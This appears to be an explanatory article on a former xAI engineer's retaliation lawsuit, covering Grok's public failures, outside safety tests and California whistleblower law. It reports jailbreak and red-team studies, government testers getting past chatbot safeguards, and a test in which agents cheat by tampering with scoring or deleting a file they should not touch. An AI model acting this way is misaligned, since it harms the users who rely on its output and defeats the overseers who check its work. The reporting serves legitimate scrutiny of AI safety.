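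xAI now measures how often Grok makes unsupported claims, which relates to one of Kim's other two warnings. The rate was 1.7% for Grok 4.6, up from 0.98% for its predecessor. The card still contains no test for racial discrimination, the subject of the other warning.

In September, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) announced entirely new safeguards and reported that the model let through only 3.3% of risky requests in the company's own cybersecurity test. These improvements are relevant to how safe Grok is today, but they are weak evidence of how safe it was in September 2025. xAI could have made them because of critics like Kim or for other reasons.

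### Outside grades and safety staff

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on subjects including risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and governance. xAI received a D overall in July 2025 and again in December, although it had finished its safety framework in between. Anthropic got the highest grade both times, a C+. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, so it is unlikely to be hostile to him.

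Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's suitability for young people "Unacceptable" in January, but the rating is less useful for understanding how xAI makes decisions.

The published documents don't give the number of safety staff, so there is no official figure to compare with Kim's three people out of 200. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people with leading roles in xAI's safety work had recently left. The next month, an anonymous former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at the company. Both reports concern the months after Kim's departure, and neither confirms his count.

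Musk responded to such criticism in February by saying that safety was everyone's job at his companies and did not need a separate department. If xAI makes the same argument in court, it may claim that Kim counted the wrong thing rather than dispute his number.

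## Grok's public failures and whether they match the warnings

Kim's lawyers write in the complaint that Grok has "proved Mr. Kim right". Grok failed publicly several times while Kim worked at xAI, and on a much larger scale after he left. But an incident supports his account only if it is the kind of failure he warned about, and it is stronger evidence if he gave the warning first. Every developer's chatbot fails sometimes, so judging Kim's accusation that xAI neglected safety also requires comparing Grok with other companies' chatbots.

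### "White genocide", May 2025

The May incident followed a smaller one in February 2025, when Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for changing the system prompt without approval.

In the early hours of 14 May, Grok began telling people on X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. One of them, who ran a baseball podcast's account, had asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). When another user asked why it was obsessed with the subject, Grok answered that its creators at xAI had instructed it to raise the topic, AFP reported in a story carried by SpaceDaily. This explanation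 was roughly correct, although chatbots often invent explanations of their own behaviour.

xAI's explanation was that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not say what had happened to whoever was responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It reversed the change, published Grok's system prompts, and promised tighter checks on edits and a monitoring team working around the clock. It also conceded that it already had a review process for prompt changes and that someone had got round it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) noted. By xAI's own account, then, staff had twice in about three months changed what Grok told the public without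 permission.

That month Grok also produced responses questioning the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same edit caused them.

The May replies were misinformation, and Kim was working at xAI at the time. But they came from a bad instruction in the system prompt, and the obvious safeguard was tighter control over who could edit it. Stronger safety training might have made Grok resist the instruction, but developers also want their models to follow the system prompt, which limits how far they would train them to resist it. No press account reports that Kim warned about who could edit the prompt.

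### "MechaHitler", July 2025

On Friday 4 July Musk told X users that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over that weekend the company added instructions to Grok's system prompt to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased. Fortune (2025) pointed out that xAI had already instructed Grok, in an update two months earlier, not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

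By Tuesday Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. It accused an X user of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods and drew attention to the account's Jewish-sounding surname. When someone asked which historical figure would best deal with Jews, it named Hitler. The accusation against the X user also appears to have been false. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the account appeared to have nothing to do with the woman in the screenshot that prompted the accusation, and what seemed to be the same video had been on TikTok since at least 2021.

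xAI stopped Grok's text replies that afternoon and apologised late on Friday. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduced the company's explanation. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had changed some code that feeds into Grok, and the change brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. To find the harmful ones, the engineers ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the bad behaviour goes away. They blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

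If a thread is full of antisemitic jokes and Grok's instructions are to match the tone and be engaging, the most likely continuation is another antisemitic joke. Musk gave a simpler explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That can't be the full explanation, because Grok made some of the Nazi references without being asked.

NPR connected the posts to the "politically incorrect" line that xAI added at the weekend and removed on Tuesday, while xAI blamed similar but older wording that it had accidentally restored on Monday night. The timing fits xAI's explanation somewhat better, since the worst posts came on Tuesday. xAI's changes to the prompt suggest that it believed this explanation. The Decoder found that the revised prompt still told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, but now only if it had empirical evidence for them. xAI also added X users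 to the sources Grok should assume were biased, which makes sense if the trouble came from echoing them.

xAI also removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. It released Grok 4 on 9 July and soon had to adjust the prompts again to fix two problems. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the memes about the scandal and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said and tried to agree. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced xAI's statement about both problems in a blog post (Willison, 2025).

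Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. The Anti-Defamation League, which had defended Musk earlier in the year, called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, announced her resignation the next morning but did not connect it with Grok.

#### Prompt or training?

xAI says the July failure began with the system prompt, while Kim worked on post-training. xAI could argue that the failure was a software mistake, which it fixed in 16 hours, and that hiring more safety trainers would not have prevented it.

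This is not a very good argument, because none of the three lines mentions Jews, Hitler or violence. xAI said they led Grok to "ignore its core values", but if a few remarks about tone can do that, post-training had not fixed those values very firmly. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content from its training text. Post-training is supposed to keep such content out of the answers.

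The danger was also familiar. In 2016, users of Twitter (now X) got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to praise Hitler within a day of its release.

#### Did Kim warn of it beforehand?

The July posts are the incident that best matches one of Kim's warnings. They appeared while he was at xAI and were plainly discriminatory. But they differ somewhat from what Kim says he found, which is that Grok tended to favour some racial groups over others, something a model can do without praising Hitler.

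The order of events is a bigger difficulty. Barrientos reports in *AI Safety Engineer Claims xAI Fired Him for Raising Grok Concerns* that Kim's work on Grok's bias, including political bias, came after the MechaHitler episode. If he first reported racial bias then, the posts did not confirm his warning and were more likely the reason he was looking for bias. He may well have given earlier warnings, but the press reports don't date them. An email from June 2025 containing such a warning would support him more on this point than anything Grok did in July.

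### The sexualised images, December 2025 to January 2026

On 29 December 2025, more than three months after Kim left, X users got a feature that let them alter photographs with Grok. They could tag Grok under someone else's picture and ask it to put the person in a bikini, remove clothes or change the pose. Many did, and Grok posted the results publicly on X.

xAI does not seem to have offered a technical cause as it had in May and July, and it is hard to see what the cause would be. Grok did what users asked. The failure lay in releasing the feature without adequate limits.

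According to The Independent, X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical blocks on undressing people on 14 January. Holyrood reported that the second change was meant to stop all users, including subscribers, from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Later that month, Nolan (2026) reported in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex* that the non-profit AI Forensics had found people could still make such images through Grok's own website or its image generator, Grok Imagine.

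#### How many images?

The New York Times (2026) reviewed nine days of posts and estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. It called this estimate conservative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were just over 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including images of men and children.

The center worked from a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. With the help of AI it classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then scaled the sample up:

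estimated total = all images × (sexualised images in sample ÷ sample size).

It found 101 sexualised images that seemed to show children, which scales up to about 23,300, or one every 41 seconds.

With a random sample of 20,000, the chance error on the estimate of 3 million is about 1% either way. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so its chance error is about 20%, and a fair range would be 19,000 to 28,000. Classification mistakes could matter more than chance error in both estimates, because judgments by software and people will differ on what is sexualised and who looks under 18.

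The center did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests and did not determine whether anyone had consented. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* repeated this caveat. Some of the 3 million may therefore show willing adults or people who don't exist. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, calls all of them deepfakes, which the count does not support. The number was still enormous, whatever the exact share of non-consensual images. The Times found that within days it exceeded whole collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites.

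X was also slow to remove the images. Of the 101 images of children in the sample, 29 were still publicly accessible in posts on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could often still view it, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

#### Regulators

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked access, and at least some of the bans ended after X added safeguards. On 26 January the European Commission announced a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's global annual revenue. The Commission warned that it might impose interim measures if X did not make meaningful changes.

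Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the images "disgusting", and the country's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened one. It is unclear how far the European, British and Californian investigations had got by early December 2026.

Minnesota went further and passed a law banning apps and websites that let people generate sexualised images of others without consent. The law took effect on 1 August 2026 and carries fines of $500,000 per violation. xAI tried to block it and failed, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

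#### Private lawsuits

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, was one of the first people to sue. She says users made sexualised images of her, including some that showed her as a minor. Musk's company countersued almost at once, arguing that X's terms of service required her to bring any dispute in Texas. She replied that she was suing over what other people had done with her pictures, and that the terms cover only her own use of the platform.

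In a proposed class action in California, several women are asking to represent everyone whom Grok's users harmed in the same way. In late July a federal judge let them stay anonymous, finding that they reasonably feared harm and retaliation if named, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In late September a judge refused to pause the case or transfer it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. Neither ruling decides whether xAI did anything unlawful.

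Two other proposed class actions contain worse allegations. The law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026), which sued in March on behalf of minors, alleges that xAI advertised a "Spicy Mode" as a premium benefit and licensed Grok to other companies' apps, whose customers used it to make abuse images of children. In the second suit, reported in August, a plaintiff alleges that xAI reuses such images to train Grok further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. No court appears to have tested either claim.

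### Independent tests

Public scandals are a poor way to compare companies, because a rival's chatbot may produce equally bad responses in private chats. Outside testers avoid this problem by sending the same requests to several models.

#### Refusing harmful requests

Stanford's AIR-Bench is the most useful of these tests for Kim's case because it covers the version of Grok 4 dated 9 July 2025, when he was still at xAI. The researchers send a model thousands of harmful requests, sorted using government rules and companies' own policies, and measure how often it refuses. A score of 1 means the model refused every request. Future of Life Institute (2025) published these results for eight developers' models, five of which are shown here.

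| Risk category | Grok 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content safety, including hate and weapons | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Societal, including political misuse and deception | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Legal and rights, including discrimination | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| System and operational, including cyberattacks | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
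| Average | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Grok 4 had the lowest average score of the eight models, and the lowest score in each of the three categories that cover Kim's warnings. These scores are hard to reconcile with xAI's own finding that Grok 4 complied with almost no harmful requests. The refusal policy in xAI's system prompt may explain the difference, if the Stanford researchers tested the model without it.

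Refusal isn't always good, yet a model that refused every request would score a perfect 1. Musk wanted Grok to refuse less than its rivals, so some of the gap was presumably deliberate. The discrimination part of the test also measures whether the model helps with bigoted requests, whereas Kim complained about bias in Grok's ordinary answers. None of the published tests uses matched prompts to compare how Grok treats different racial groups.

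#### Weapons

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tested how much it would cost to break four models' safeguards. Its researchers split known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) into components, had software recombine them, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which they define as reusable tricks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology.

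FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 was the least resistant to attack of the models tested. Developing an attack that drew harmful information from it in every field tested cost $58, and developing one that drew out only information about cyberattacks cost $24. Developing an attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

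xAI had reported that one set of attacks on Grok 4.5 succeeded only 1.5% of the time. The two results need not conflict. Suppose someone tries 1,000 tricks, of which 985 never work and 15 always do. The average success rate is 1.5%, but an attacker who finds one of the 15 can use it again and again. FAR.AI measured the price of finding it, and for this danger that is the more informative number.

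Cisco, the networking company, found a different weakness when it tested 15 models. When Grok 4.1 Fast answered without reasoning first, attacks spread over several messages succeeded more often than single requests, by more than 54 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate rose from 2% for single requests to 11% for the longer attacks. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut the success rate of the longer attacks by about 45 points, so its safety depended heavily on a setting that users might never see.

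In covert tests in spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained attack plans from all four (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). Two of the chatbots helped with a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two helped with an attack on the electrical grid. The office judged the plans feasible, and each took under 12 hours.

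The investigators assigned the chatbots to the two scenarios at random and hid their names in the results. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) confirmed that the office's summary does not show which chatbot produced which plan. Grok therefore helped plan either a bombing or an attack on the grid, and readers cannot tell whether its plan was better or worse than the others. This only partly supports Kim's fear about bombs, and it also helps xAI, because chatbots from the most careful developers failed the same test.

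The independent tests on biological weapons measure whether Grok will answer questions about them. None shows that a novice could make a pathogen with Grok's help.

#### Politics and truth

The New York Times tested how xAI's prompt changes had shifted Grok's politics by putting 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its developer interface, using versions of the system prompt that xAI had published for different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the 16 May prompt declined to answer without "neutral statistics", but with the 6 July prompt it answered. According to The Decoder, the Times concluded that xAI had pushed Grok's answers to the right overall.

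The method is well controlled because only the instructions differ between the versions, but the reporters could not be sure they had recreated exactly what users saw at the time. It provides little evidence of how Grok compares with other chatbots.

In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence, which NPR said was true. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it, and new instructions followed in July. This bears on Kim's portrait of Musk, who could have wanted tests for biological weapons while also wanting Grok to agree with him about politics. If Kim's warnings about political bias and misinformation covered changes like this one, Musk as well as Ba was an obstacle to addressing them.

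There are examples of Grok posting falsehoods in general, but few comparable figures. Czopek (2025) reviewed four incidents for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* and thought that Grok's training and the material it gathers had both probably contributed to the July posts. Four incidents can't give an error rate, and the tests above measure willingness to help with deception more than unintended errors.

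#### Cheating

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a large set of results called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its tests measures how often AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, cheat to finish ordinary jobs. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the researchers use 25 scenarios and repeat each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

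Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, near the bottom of 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok, at 62.8%, so cheating rates can differ widely between models from the same developer.

This is a bad result for xAI, but an agent deleting the wrong file is a different kind of failure from those Kim reportedly named, such as discrimination, falsehoods and bomb-making instructions. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) argues that the result is still worrying because a model that cheats when little is at stake may also cheat when more is. That may be right, but it concerns a model xAI released a year after Kim left.

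Gray Swan also tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which would be more relevant. Single attempts got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Gemini 4 Neon, both rates were about 6%. The tracker's front page gives no such figures for Grok.

### Did Grok prove Kim right?

| Evidence | Was Kim at xAI? | Closest reported warning | How good is the match? |
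| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "White genocide" replies, May 2025 | Yes | Misinformation | Loose, since someone told Grok to say it |
| "MechaHitler" posts, July 2025 | Yes | Discrimination | Good, if he gave the warning before July |
| AIR-Bench scores for Grok 4 | Yes, when xAI released the model | All three | Good on refusals, silent on racial bias |
| Sexualised images, from December 2025 | No | None | Poor |
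| Government attack-planning tests, spring 2026 | No | Weapons | Fair, but rivals failed too |
| FAR.AI's jailbreak costs, July 2026 | No | Weapons | Good by type, ten months late |
| Gray Swan's cheating test, December 2026 | No | None | Poor |

Kim's warnings were broad, so they are easy to confirm. A prediction in 2024 that a popular chatbot would say something racist, say something false and help someone plan an attack would have been right about most popular chatbots. A stronger version of his claim is that Grok was worse than its rivals because xAI put too little into safeguards. Results from AIR-Bench and FAR.AI support the claim that Grok was worse fairly well. It is plausible that underinvestment was the cause, and FAR.AI's researchers argue that other companies were already using the defences Grok lacked, but they could not see xAI's staffing or budget.

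Later tests are weaker evidence than they look because at least half of xAI's founders, including Ba, had left by the time it released Grok 4.5 and 4.7. Poor safeguards in 2026 may reflect the same habits or new decisions by new managers.

The image scandal is the incident most people will have heard of, and Barrientos reports that Kim's lawyers cite it as further evidence of inadequate safeguards. But neither Wiessner nor Mekelburg and Arroyo mention any warning from Kim about sexual images. On what is public, he can fairly say that xAI ignored his general advice and went on to release a dangerous feature, but not that he saw this one coming. The scandal also happened after he lost his job, so it can't have been Ba's reason for getting rid of him. Kim doesn't need it to show that his warnings were protected, because California law can protect a warning that never comes true. But a jury might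 be more moved by it than by anything that happened in 2025, so xAI has a good reason to ask the judge to keep it out of the trial.

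## Which safety warnings the law protects

Kim has to prove that at least one of his warnings was a protected disclosure, which is a report of suspected wrongdoing that an employer can't legally punish an employee for making. He doesn't have to prove that Grok was dangerous. If none of his warnings was protected, xAI could lawfully have fired him for complaining about safety, because employment in California is normally "at will", which means an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid.

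His retaliation claim almost certainly rests on section 1102.5(b) of the California Labor Code, the state's main whistleblower law.

### What section 1102.5(b) covers

California's § 1102.5 bars an employer from retaliating against an employee for giving information to a government agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation" of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. FindLaw publishes the full text. Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* dates the last amendment to 1 January 2024, so the same wording probably applied for all of Kim's time at xAI.

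The law does not protect a warning just because it describes a danger. If an engineer warns that a chatbot could help someone grow anthrax, a court will still ask which law the company was breaking. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, the law firm's summary, says the section also protects reports of a threat to public health or safety, but subdivision (b) contains no such words. A whistleblower notice from CSUDH, a California state university, does mention safety, but it refers to unsafe working conditions for staff.

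The section applies whether or not reporting problems was part of Kim's job, so xAI can't argue that he was only doing the work it paid him for when he looked for bias and reported it. It also covers an employer who acts because it "believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information". Kim never gave his September presentation, but if Ba expected the slides to show law-breaking and dismissed him to keep the leadership from seeing them, the dismissal could still be illegal. This part of the section wouldn't help Kim if the slides only argued for more staff and more tests.

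Subdivision (c) separately protects an employee who refuses to take part in illegal activity. It could matter if xAI pressed Kim to bypass safety features, as he reportedly testified in October 2026. But it has no reasonable-belief clause and refers to an activity that "would result in a violation", so Kim might have to show that the bypass was actually illegal. No press account reports that he refused.

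### Telling a boss what he already knows

Until the legislature amended the section in 2013, it covered only reports to government agencies, so it would not have covered Kim's complaints to Ba. Even after the amendment, some courts held that an employee can't "disclose" to a boss something the boss already knows, least of all the boss's own misconduct.

The California Supreme Court rejected that view in the case of a bartender at an Orange County nightclub. In April 2014 she complained to the owner that he owed her wages for three shifts. He fired her, threatened to report her to the immigration authorities and told her never to come back. The Court of Appeal had concluded that she disclosed nothing, because the owner already knew he hadn't paid her.

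Justice Liu wrote for the California Supreme Court in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023) that an employee can disclose a violation simply by calling attention to it. He pointed out that Californians selling a house must "disclose" whether it has an oven, though buyers can often see that for themselves. He also gave practical reasons. The person breaking the law is often well placed to stop, and an employee who backed up a colleague's complaint could lose protection under a rule that protected only new information.

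Kim's complaints can be disclosures even if xAI already knew what he was reporting. This removes what might have been a strong defence for xAI, since Ba presumably knew how few people worked on safety, and after 8 July 2025 anyone who read the news knew that Grok could be antisemitic.

### Illegal or just unwise?

The lawyer the court appointed to argue the other side warned that this reading would "convert everyday workplace disputes into whistleblower cases". Liu answered that the employee's belief in a violation must be objectively reasonable, and that the section doesn't cover "disagreements over discretionary decisions, policy choices, interpersonal dynamics, or other nonactionable issues".

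Much of what Kim reportedly said, such as that xAI was moving too fast, sounds like a disagreement of that kind. Having only three people on safety training may be reckless, but no federal or California law in 2025 set a minimum number.

But a policy dispute can also be a report of law-breaking. The leading discussion is in the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College Dist.* (2012). Pamela Mize-Kurzman was a dean at a community college north of San Francisco. She told her superiors, among other things, that a proposed grant seemed to reserve public scholarship money for Latino students, and that a new policy of letting students register while they owed fees was illegal. At trial, the two sides' legal experts disagreed about whether the college had to turn away students who owed fees. The judge told the jury that debatable differences of opinion about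 policy were not protected, and the jury found against her.

The appeal judges ordered a new trial, partly because of that instruction. Section 1102.5(b) protects an employee who reasonably believes that a policy is illegal, even if experts could disagree about the law and even if she also thinks the policy is foolish. It does not protect an employee who says only that a policy is foolish. The judges also said that a whistleblower's motives are irrelevant, so evidence that Kim disliked Ba or wanted his job would not help xAI on this question.

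The California Court of Appeal accepted another instruction that could hurt Kim. Under it, efforts to find out whether a practice is legal are not disclosures. Liu later disapproved the decision where it conflicted with his own, mainly on reports of facts the employer already knows, but he did not discuss this instruction. So testing Grok for racial bias might not count as a disclosure, though telling Ba that the tests had found illegal bias would.

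It is less clear whether Kim had to use a word like "illegal". The section's test is what he had reason to believe, and it doesn't require him to have cited a statute. Mize-Kurzman hadn't told the college's president that she thought one of the practices she complained about was illegal, because she assumed the president knew. The appeal judges sent the case back without deciding whether that mattered. For Kim it is partly a question of evidence. The lawsuit, as quoted by Claims Journal, alleges that he repeatedly complained that unlawful acts were "virtually guaranteed". If his emails from the time contain the same complaint, xAI will find it hard to argue that his lawyers added the legal point afterwards.

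### Which law was xAI breaking?

Kim's lawyers say xAI's neglect of safety violated laws, including those on internet regulation, consumer protection, unfair business practices, and arms and explosives, according to Bellan. Kim will need to identify particular statutes or rules, because naming a field of law is not enough under section 1102.5(b). xAI can point to gaps in all the obvious ones.

#### Discrimination

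Kim's warnings about racial bias seem the most likely to be protected, because he says he found the bias and reported it several times, and because discrimination law is long established. Federal and California law forbid racial discrimination in hiring, housing, lending and services to the public.

xAI's best answer is that no federal or California law in 2025 required a language model's answers to be even-handed. An employer that uses a biased model to reject applicants may break the law, but that is the employer's decision. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act requires businesses to serve customers equally whatever their race, but a claim of racial discrimination under it generally requires intent, and no press report has Kim saying that xAI meant Grok to favour anyone.

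Kim can reply that developers may share the responsibility. In July 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco let a rejected job applicant sue Workday, whose software screens applications, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. An engineer in California could reasonably have concluded from such cases that selling a model with a known racial bias was legally dangerous. California's civil rights regulator adopted rules on automated hiring tools, but they took effect on 1 October 2025, about two weeks after Kim says Ba dismissed him.

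Kim's argument would be much stronger if he could show that xAI's customers were using Grok to make decisions about people, or were about to. Without that evidence, he was reporting a defect that might lead someone else to break the law.

#### Weapons

Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime or knows that the learner intends to use it for one. A company whose chatbot answers a stranger will rarely know what the stranger intends. The federal ban on biological weapons also requires knowledge. xAI can therefore argue that Kim described a horrifying possibility, but that the user would be the one committing the crime if it happened.

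Export law may help Kim more. The US arms export rules can impose civil penalties on a company that sends controlled technical data to a foreigner without a licence, even by accident, and people all over the world use Grok. But the rules exempt information that is already public, which is most of what a language model learns from. Kim would need a reason, such as a test result, to think that Grok could give out controlled data, and the reports of his weapons warning describe only a worry.

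#### Consumer protection and unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission Act and California's Unfair Competition Law both forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. Either could apply if xAI told customers that Grok was safe or well tested, knowing it wasn't. xAI made public statements about its testing in its safety framework and model cards. If Kim had told his superiors that those statements were false, he would have a strong claim to protection, but the press has not reported that he did.

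The word "unfair" is broad enough to cover almost any irresponsible decision about a product. That helps Kim's case, but a judge may be reluctant to read the word so broadly, because nearly every disagreement about safety would then count as a report of law-breaking.

#### Misinformation and internet regulation

Kim's warnings about misinformation are probably the weakest basis for his lawsuit, since most false statements are legal in the United States. Defamation and deceiving customers are exceptions, but nobody has reported that he warned about either.

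"Internet regulation" could mean many things. The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. That law would fit the scandal of the following winter better than it fits anything Kim is known to have said.

#### What if he misunderstood the law?

Kim is an engineer, and he may have been wrong about some of this. An honest and reasonable mistake shouldn't cost him the protection, since the section requires only reasonable cause to believe. Employers still contest this point. Plaintiff Magazine (2026) describes a case in which a jury found for Contreras, an employee who had sued a company called Green Thumb. The trial judge then threw out the whistleblower part of the verdict because Contreras had misunderstood the law he relied on, and Contreras appealed. The section's wording favours employees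 in his position if their misunderstanding was reasonable.

Kim needs only one protected warning, but it must have contributed to his dismissal. That could be a problem for him because the law seems most likely to protect his reports of racial bias, while the presentation and the dispute over Grok Code 1 came closest to his dismissal.

### Is a prediction enough?

"Virtually guaranteed" is a prediction, whereas section 1102.5(b) refers to information that "discloses a violation", in the present tense. The legislature wrote "would result in a violation" in the next subdivision, so xAI can argue that it deliberately left future violations out of subdivision (b).

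Kim's best authority is Liu's statement that a disclosure may call attention to "a legal violation or potential violation". But Liu was explaining the word "disclose" in a case where the employer had already broken the law, so the phrase doesn't settle whether the section protects a warning given before any violation. It does fit Liu's view that the section exists partly to give employers a chance to put things right, since employees can't help prevent a violation if they have to wait for it to happen before reporting it.

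The California Court of Appeal drew on a federal case in which the judges held that a warning about a violation that hasn't happened yet can be protected if the violation is imminent. The federal judges refused to extend this protection to "any mere thought, suggestion, or discussion" of something that might be illegal, because they wanted staff and managers to be able to discuss their options freely.

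On that approach, much depends on how specific Kim was. "If we neglect safety, we will break some law eventually" is probably too vague, since it is true of many companies. "We are about to release this model without a test that the law requires" would describe an imminent violation. Kim can also argue that he was reporting a current problem, because the public was already using Grok when he complained. If its bias was illegal, the violation was happening every day. That seems a better argument than defending a prediction, though he would still have to name the law that the bias violated.

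### Grok Code 1 and European law

Kim's allegation that Ba misdescribed Grok Code 1 to avoid European testing may be the hardest to bring under section 1102.5(b). The section lists state and federal statutes and local, state and federal rules, but not foreign law, so the natural reading is that a breach of the EU's AI Act doesn't count. No California court seems to have decided the point.

His lawyers could try to bring the episode under American law through California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers fraudulent business practices. They might argue that misdescribing a model to get it on sale sooner was one. They would have to explain who was deceived and how that harmed the public or a competitor in California. A judge might accept this argument, but it is indirect.

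Bellan quotes the complaint's account of what Ba did and of Musk having to intervene, but doesn't quote anything about what Kim said at the time. If Kim didn't report the episode to anyone, he made no disclosure, even if Ba was breaking the law. The episode might still help a jury understand Ba's attitude to testing.

### The inspector at the aircraft factory

Kim's other claim, wrongful discharge, doesn't depend on section 1102.5. It comes from *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), in which an oil company employee said he was fired for refusing to help fix petrol prices. The California Supreme Court held that employees can sue for damages if their dismissal violated a fundamental public policy.

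The closest comparison to Kim is probably Richard Green, a quality control inspector at a company that made fuselage and wing parts. From 1990 he noticed that the company was shipping parts that had failed his team's inspections. He complained to supervisors, managers and the company's president, but never to the government. According to Green, the company changed its practices for one customer, Northrop, but kept sending defective parts to Boeing. He began photocopying inspection reports as proof. In March 1991 the company closed his night shift, citing a fall in orders, and dismissed him while keeping several other inspectors, some less experienced than he was.

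In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998), Justice Chin wrote for the majority that Green could take his case to trial. Section 1102.5 didn't help Green, because it didn't then cover complaints made inside a company. But Chin found a public policy of keeping aircraft safe in federal aviation regulations, and Green's complaints served that policy.

To qualify, a policy must be "tethered to fundamental policies that are delineated in constitutional or statutory provisions", though regulations made under a statute can supply the detail. The policy must also be substantial, concern the public and not just the employer, and have existed when the employer dismissed the employee. The courts set these limits to keep judges from inventing public policy.

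Like Green, Kim worked on the quality of a product, found what he considered a serious defect and complained internally to people who wanted to ship it. In both cases, strangers would bear the harm. Preventing racial discrimination and keeping biological weapons out of people's hands are both plainly fundamental policies. Courts had already accepted this for preventing sex and age discrimination before Green's case.

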